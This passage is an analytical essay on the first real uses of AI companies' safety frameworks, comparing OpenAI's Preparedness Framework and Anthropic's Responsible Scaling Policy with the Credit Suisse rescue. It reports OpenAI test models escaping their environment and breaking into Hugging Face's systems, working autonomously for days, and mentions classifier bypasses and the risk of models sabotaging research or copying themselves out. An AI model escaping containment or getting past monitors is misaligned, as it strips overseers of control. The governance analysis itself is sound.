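The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse with their foreign counterparts. Eva Hüpkes's paper on the bank's failure describes how the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and issued emergency regulations so that a rival, UBS, could take over the bank. According to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, they judged that a merger would disrupt the financial system less. The resolution plan would have imposed losses on more of the bank's creditors and needed less public support.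 The authorities still wiped out one class of Credit Suisse's bonds, which overturned the order in which creditors had expected to bear losses.

The Swiss authorities bypassed the framework openly and gave their reasons. In the short term, the takeover kept the system stable and prevented the trouble from spreading. The FSB's review defended both the Swiss decision and the framework. As quoted in Starling Insights' *FSB Reports on Credit Suisse Rescue* (2023), it concluded that events showed the framework was sound because it had given the Swiss "an executable alternative" to the solution they preferred.

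Even unused, the resolution plan may have strengthened the Swiss position in negotiations with UBS by giving them another option. But the decision not to use it is weak evidence that it would have worked, and the FSB was judging a system that it had designed. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the FSB acknowledged that the episode raised questions about why the authorities had not chosen resolution.

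Part of the answer may be that the plan was untried. To officials with a weekend to save a bank, a merger, which bankers have carried out many times, will usually look safer than a procedure that nobody has used on anything as large. The plan therefore stays untried and looks just as risky when the next large bank fails. Creditors notice this, and if they start to expect the authorities to arrange a merger instead of imposing losses, they have less reason to worry about lending to a badly run bank. The plan then loses some of its effect long before anyone has to decide whether to use it.

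## Launch dates and unclear wording in OpenAI's framework

Public officials, not the bank, decided whether to use the resolution plan for Credit Suisse. OpenAI fills that role itself under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. Its staff run the tests, and its chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision.

OpenAI's current rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results and recommends what to do. Company leaders appoint the panel's members and can decide without it, though the board of directors can reverse their decisions.

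Parts of the framework had their first real use with GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

### GPT-4o and a week of testing

GPT-4o, a model built to power ChatGPT, was the framework's first major application. Most of what outsiders know about how that went comes from a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

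Testers fitted the evaluations into a week, despite complaints from employees. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff.

Everyone agrees that the testing took a week, and nobody in the report describes a test that the team skipped. They disagree about whether a week was enough to do it properly.

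The team had also prepared more carefully than the party invitation suggests. It held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, senior executives agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback plan is the best evidence that the run wasn't just a formality, because leaders could have rejected the new version without cancelling the launch. The evidence against this is the lack of time to analyse the results, which the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group about. A clearly alarming result would probably still have stopped the new version, but an unclear one would have called for more tests, and the schedule had no room for them. Employees expected the model to pass, and OpenAI never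 had to use the fallback.

Held said that OpenAI initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI postponed the voice feature until the autumn because of safety tests. Safety work therefore changed what customers received, although the delay may have been unrelated to the framework's tests for catastrophic risks.

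Outsiders could not check GPT-4o's safety results when it launched, because OpenAI published neither the scorecard it had promised nor the tests behind it. The scorecard was supposed to rate each type of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models that scored Medium or below. OpenAI said only that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category, which would be true even if the testers had never settled whether a particular risk was Low or Medium.

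A rushed final test matters less if staff have already tested a similar version and left a margin for error. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, which counts in its favour. But its original framework appeared to rely on testing the final model, and that was the test OpenAI rushed.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The preparedness team's representative recalled people saying, "Let's not do it again." The 2025 version of the framework relies more on automated tests, which OpenAI considered better suited to frequent releases.

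### One requirement with two readings

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's mark on all three tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on a computer network, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model.

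OpenAI put a lot of work into the safeguards against customer misuse that came with the High threshold. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat one of them, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. They found six methods that got past it on every example they tried. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over these, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps.

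The dispute was about a different danger, misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's staff use its models for research, and a model good at hacking could in theory sabotage their work or copy itself outside the company. For models rated High in cybersecurity, one line in the framework's table of requirements calls for safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for details.

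OpenAI did not claim to have met this requirement. It was monitoring how its staff used the model, but acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal report the framework calls for, because the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards. In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

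The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The danger described in the same row of the table is that a model could compromise OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the danger requires autonomy, it would make sense to apply the safeguard only to autonomous models.

But the column that lists the requirements contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is also harder to accept because of the appendix that the column refers to. The appendix lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm, and one is to use tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act on its own. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement, rather than assume it and conclude that the requirement did not apply.

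OpenAI could not have convincingly shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests of this ability and relied on substitutes. US government testers had also seen the model continue to make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. That does not prove the model had long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, but it makes it harder to assume the model lacked it.

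OpenAI also had time to clarify the wording. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for an earlier Codex model that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". It released GPT-5.3-Codex about three months later.

### The allegations under California law

The dispute had legal consequences because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had taken effect in January. The law holds large developers to their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they comply. Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that internal experts,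 including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

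OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its interpretation in the system card, because outsiders would otherwise have had much less information.

There appears to have been no official finding on the February allegation. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, but he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court may therefore examine the company's conduct without deciding what the disputed line means. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's response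 that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the new document, OpenAI is supposed to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control.

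In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirms that the system cards do not mention tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. The company may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but then nobody outside it can tell whether it carried out this step on the document's first real use.

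### The first interpreter of a rule

The disputed line about misalignment caused OpenAI no problems for almost ten months. No model had reached High in cybersecurity, so both readings led to the same actions, and staff had little reason to notice that the line was ambiguous. The wording was a latent defect, much like the unused 21st field in CrowdStrike's template.

The strict reading became difficult to follow only when OpenAI had a finished model to release. The company would have had to build safeguards it admitted it did not have, or restrict its own staff's use of its best coding model. Under the lenient reading, it could go ahead without doing either. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with GPT-4o, although unclear wording was not involved. Its leaders had already fixed the launch date, so the testing had to fit into the time left.

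The people who had to choose between the readings worked for OpenAI, which stood to lose from the stricter one. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that this arrangement leads to weak compliance even when nobody is negligent, because a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. No independent body settles such disputes before a model's release. Gallagher contrasts this with accounting, where a separate board writes the standards that auditors apply to companies.

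Letting a company interpret its own rules makes some sense, because the company knows what its staff meant when they wrote them and understands its models better than outsiders do. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to set the best standards.

But outsiders can't easily verify what a company originally meant, especially if the company explains its meaning only when a product depends on the answer. The same clarification would have been more persuasive in November 2025, before the company had a finished model that depended on it.

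### What counts as Critical

If OpenAI is more tempted to read the framework leniently when complying is more burdensome, the temptation should be greatest at the Critical threshold, where the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and build working attacks on them in many well-protected, important systems, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. This leaves a lot to judgement, because the wording does not specify how many systems count as "many" or whether a model has to succeed at every level of severity.

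In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked specialists whether those models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" they had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading suggested so too, but the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models met the threshold.

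Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He argued that because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy to justify leaving out the misalignment safeguards.

Based on later tests, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time of the incident would probably have prevented it. If so, the company had useful protections but was not applying them to its internal testing. The strict reading might still not have prevented the incident, because the disputed line covers "large-scale internal deployment" and OpenAI could have argued that a test is not a deployment.

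### Astra and the August pauses

Astra was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and it had no part in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused any work on it that did not meet the new requirements.

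OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. By then, experts had used the model to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The model was at first released only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

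There were several pauses, though news coverage often referred to only one. Most concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, including Astra | Making its training systems more secure after the July incident | After two weeks |
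| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Setting stricter safety and security standards for training | OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra might be Critical | Gradually, as staff moved the work to more secure systems |

OpenAI paused for two weeks in response to the July incident, so the pause is not evidence that the Critical rule worked. The restrictions announced on 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI linked them directly to the possibility that Astra was Critical.

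### What OpenAI had specified beforehand

OpenAI had published very little about what it would do if a model reached Critical. The framework's appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High. The company wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". A commentary on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The same version shifted priority from safety drills to continual testing of the safeguards.

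OpenAI therefore wrote much of its standard while Astra was in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes requirements the company defined in the weeks after the July incident. Staff had to isolate risky work from the internet and monitor Astra whenever it used tools. If they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

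OpenAI had still not updated the framework. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the document, but its announcement of the Critical designation two weeks later did not mention a new version.

Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development is debatable. It continued smaller-scale training and any work on Astra that met the new controls. It could defend this by arguing that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical. But in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level, and the same approach would have required a full halt in August until the new standard was ready.

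OpenAI has a better defence in the wording of the rule, which requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards. On that reading, work could resume as soon as OpenAI had written suitable requirements, provided that the work met them. This makes the rule weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI itself decides whether the requirements are good enough. Another part of the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI judges that as well.

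In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI both designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and never had to announce a full halt. It may have needed until then to finish both assessments.

### How far Astra counts against the hypothesis

Despite these problems, the first use of the Critical threshold clearly had real effects. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It acted on 7 August without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's response shows that companies do not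 always choose the least demanding reading of a rule on its first use.

It is harder to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework. After the July incident, OpenAI faced intense public attention and had already begun to secure its training systems, so it might have slowed down even without a written rule. The framework's clearest effect was the extra monitoring of Astra, which OpenAI says it added after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical.

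The length of the delay is also unclear. Astra came out 27 days after the August warning, but OpenAI did not say when it had originally planned to release the model. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

The timing of the warning may help explain why Astra's case went better than the earlier ones. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before the tests began. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained its reading of the rule on the day it released the model. In August, OpenAI called Astra an upcoming model and gave no release date, so it could delay the launch without publicly breaking a promise to customers.

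## Incomplete coverage and late changes in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's staff had an easier start with their Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) than OpenAI, which had to settle the meaning of its rules while it had a finished model to release. During the policy's first year, from September 2023, none of Anthropic's models needed more than the baseline safeguards. The first real uses of the policy were therefore routine evaluations, which staff had to repeat every three months to check that no model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

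### Four lapses in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the policy's exact requirements in four ways. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late. Staff had replaced the policy's named tasks for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, as one reading of it required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as giving it several attempts and counting the best. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish the policy's safety buffer, a sixfold margin of scale between the tested models and the danger level.

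These lapses are much less serious than hollow execution. Evaluations that finish three days late can still find a dangerous ability, and the company can still act on the result. The missing elicitation techniques are the most serious of the four lapses, because a model can look less capable than it is when testers leave them out. But staff had recorded this limitation in their internal report, whereas the report from a hollow run looks complete.

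Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the rule. The new version of the RSP extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. The new rules may well be better, but a company that relaxes a requirement after missing it will have a better compliance record next time even if its staff work as before. The list includes only the lapses that Anthropic had noticed.

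### Activating safeguards early

Anthropic first used the RSP's stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, meant to stop customers from misusing a model, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of its weights. The RSP required ASL-3 if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below that threshold.

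Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. After launching its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to activate the safeguards early, to have them ready before they became compulsory and to start finding their faults. Opus 4 then did clearly better than the older model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic kept the option of returning to the baseline safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

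The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had already offered outside testers rewards for getting past them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but still wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

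Anthropic avoided much of the pressure that OpenAI's staff had faced with GPT-4o by activating ASL-3 early. If it had applied ASL-3 only to a model that it had shown to be dangerous, an unclear test result would have forced it to choose between delaying the launch and launching without the safeguards. Instead, it could release the model with the safeguards and continue testing. The safeguards used some extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. In this respect, the first use of ASL-3 counts against the hypothesis, because the procedure changed what customers received before anyone had proved that the change was necessary.

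### A security standard narrowed eight days before the launch

Anthropic had changed the security standard on 14 May, in version 2.2 of the RSP. Until then, ASL-3 security had to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working under pressure from a state. Under the new version, it no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons danger depended on many people gaining access to an unguarded model. They were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a method of reliably bypassing the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. A second threshold, for models that could automate AI research, also required ASL-3 security, but Anthropic thought the main danger there was sabotage by the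 model itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the launch. He thought the excluded group might include much of the technical staff, because it appeared to cover anyone with access to systems that processed the weights. Outside criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so he doubted that a company could protect itself well against them without planning for insiders. He also disagreed about AI research, because a less careful developer that stole a capable model could use it to speed up its own work.

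Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company's security did not meet the old standard then, Anthropic was out of compliance until it changed the standard. Greenblatt acknowledged that there were innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had complied, because they didn't know when the company had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 or what had prompted the change.

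The criticism doesn't establish a breach, but the timing still makes the change less persuasive, as it did for OpenAI's late clarification with GPT-5.3-Codex. Greenblatt credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its revisions, and considered other companies' security commitments worse.

### The promise to define ASL-4

A second dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on launch day that the company had activated ASL-3 without defining ASL-4.

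A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed the levels in October 2024 to refer to sets of safeguards instead of types of model. The company later added that its current policy did contain the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that Anthropic had originally promised both the thresholds and the tests that would warn of a model approaching them, and that the current policy had only the thresholds.

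With version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. According to the changelog, it did so because the thresholds did not fall into neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic therefore complied with the policy in force when it launched Opus 4, but it had dropped the more demanding promise 52 days before that promise would have fallen due.

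A reader could easily have missed this, because the summary on Anthropic's website described version 2.1 as making "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Zhu's study of revisions to AI companies' frameworks found that such partial disclosure was common. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, because the board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself to account. That requirement makes a careless change less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the public learns what has changed.

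### Eleven months without the classifiers

Neither dispute concerned the largest known failure in the first use of ASL-3. Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure about this work in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment that the RSP now requires, on 14 August 2026. From the first activation in May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

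The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off logging as well as blocking, so the conversations never reached the systems that would normally have reviewed them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. The vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it was worried about.

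The company still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message people had sent during the period.

| Transcripts in the retrospective review | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

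Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning fits its view in 2025 that someone building a weapon would need repeated help over a long period.

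The review covered all the messages rather than a sample, but staff read only 92 of the flagged transcripts. The result also depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 5 having recognised harmful requests, which a determined attacker would have tried to disguise.

The fault left traffic unprotected from the first day, but it took eleven months to discover. The defect in CrowdStrike's software, by contrast, was latent and did nothing until a particular file arrived. Software engineers can usually measure how many of their machines have a control, but here the setting that removed the control also removed the records that would have revealed its absence. A list of failures by date of discovery would place this one in April 2026, although it began with the first use almost a year earlier.

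The classifiers could still block customers' requests throughout the period, and outsiders still earned rewards for finding ways past them. But someone trying to break a classifier tests only the traffic that passes through it. To find the gap, staff would have needed to list every route by which people could reach a model and send a harmless test request through each one.

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had exploited a separate flaw on the same platforms to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of weights or customer data. After the larger gap, the company wrote that it now thought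 "other, similar issues" were more likely to exist.

### The correction of February's rating

The classifier gap was still open when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026), dated February. The report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included the classifiers and manual vetting of any users exempt from them. At the time, contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted were using its models without the classifiers.

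In August, Anthropic changed its February rating to "low". According to The Next Web, the company acknowledged that the first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A commentary on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also describes the change as retroactive. The practice report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the previous autumn could not have exposed the gap, because it covered misalignment, not misuse.

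The corrected rating would probably not have changed any decision in February. In its summary, Anthropic had called all four assessed risks low and concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop and release its models outweighed them. The corrected rating of "low" for one of the four fits that summary as well as the original rating did. The error may have been small, or the ratings may be too coarse for an error of this kind to affect the conclusion.

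Even so, the second report improved on the first in an important way. Anthropic reported in detail its noteworthy departures from the safeguards it had described, as the RSP requires, although the facts were embarrassing and outsiders were unlikely to discover them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long and often critical commentary, Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had revealed beyond what was required.

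Anthropic was also short of time for the August report. According to The Next Web, it had a copy of its model Mythos 5 check a draft against internal records, and the model judged one section more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. The report covered the company's position on 15 July and came out 30 days later, the longest interval the RSP allows. Anthropic had introduced that limit on 8 July to avoid rushed analysis of recent events.

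### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic had published nine versions of the RSP by July 2026, five of them that year, so it was not unusual for a rule to be five weeks old when the report came out.

| Version | In effect from | Days since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case for safety; allowed longer between evaluations |
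| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added thresholds; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrote the whole policy; introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews |
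| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Reworded the threshold for new types of weapon |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Reworded the AI research threshold; let Risk Reports stop at a set date |

These changes varied in how much they made the procedure new again. Version 3.0 replaced most of the policy, while version 3.2 did not change the evaluations. But Anthropic published four versions between its first Risk Report and its second, so staff wrote the second under different rules from those they had just practised.

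Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's commitments. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Two weeks before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but it had also written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence.

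The rewording in version 3.3 had a more direct effect. The threshold for new types of weapon had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covered only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the danger it was worried about. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old threshold, in which case Anthropic's plan called for extending the ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models.

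Mowshowitz worried that the new wording left out other ways a model could contribute to such weapons. He now expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

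Changes also tend to cluster before a decision for an innocent reason, which is that people notice ambiguities when they have to apply a rule. So the direction of a change is more informative than its date. The changes to ASL-3 security and the weapons threshold made compliance easier, while the Trust's new power made outside scrutiny more likely, though the Trust had not used it as of August.

### Crossing the AI research threshold

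The AI research threshold is meant to warn that AI is speeding up its own development. Under version 3.4, a company-wide acceleration is enough to cross it, even if no model can replace Anthropic's researchers. Crossing it requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they otherwise would, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

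Anthropic had clarified this wording twice before having to apply it. In April 2026 it specified that the wording referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress. In July it added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

The cut-off date for the August Risk Report came a week after the July change. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The report's private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

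METR, which had also reviewed this part of the February report, saw the private version. It calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that the acceleration was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the public report had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

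METR published its own estimate the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. A measurement that imprecise cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the August statement that the company was below the threshold sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.

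Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An earlier version of the filing had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. As with ASL-3, the company acted before it had proof, which is the purpose of an early warning. But this time an outside group had already published an argument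 that the threshold had been met.

The practical consequences are less clear than they were for ASL-3. Crossing the AI research threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause unless, for example, it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. A model that crosses the threshold does count as "highly capable" under the RSP, which requires a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model.

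That definition may not fit what happened in November. Anthropic crossed the threshold as a company, based on models it had not yet built. Zinner notes that the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. If no existing model counts as highly capable, Anthropic could argue that the review is still optional. It may have to decide whether it accepts that reading by mid-February 2027, when the next Risk Report is due.

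## Dry runs before the result counts

OpenAI and Anthropic both found problems in their rules when a product or a report already depended on the result. A company can look for such problems earlier by holding a dry run.

Dry runs are best at revealing faults that don't depend on anyone's motives. If a form asks for a figure that no department produces, someone will notice the first time they try to fill it in. If two managers each think the other approves delays, the dry run will stall when it reaches them. It may also show that stages that look short on separate schedules add up to more days than the company has.

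The 20-step review described earlier, in which each step had a 97 percent chance of working, gives a rough idea of how much a rehearsal can help. Suppose that every failure comes from a fault in the step itself, and that staff rehearse 15 of the steps and fix all the faults in them. Only five steps can then fail, and the chance of a clean run rises from 54 to about 86 percent (0.97 to the power of 5). But the five steps left out are likely to be the awkward ones, such as telling customers that a launch is off.

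### Simulated patients in new hospital units

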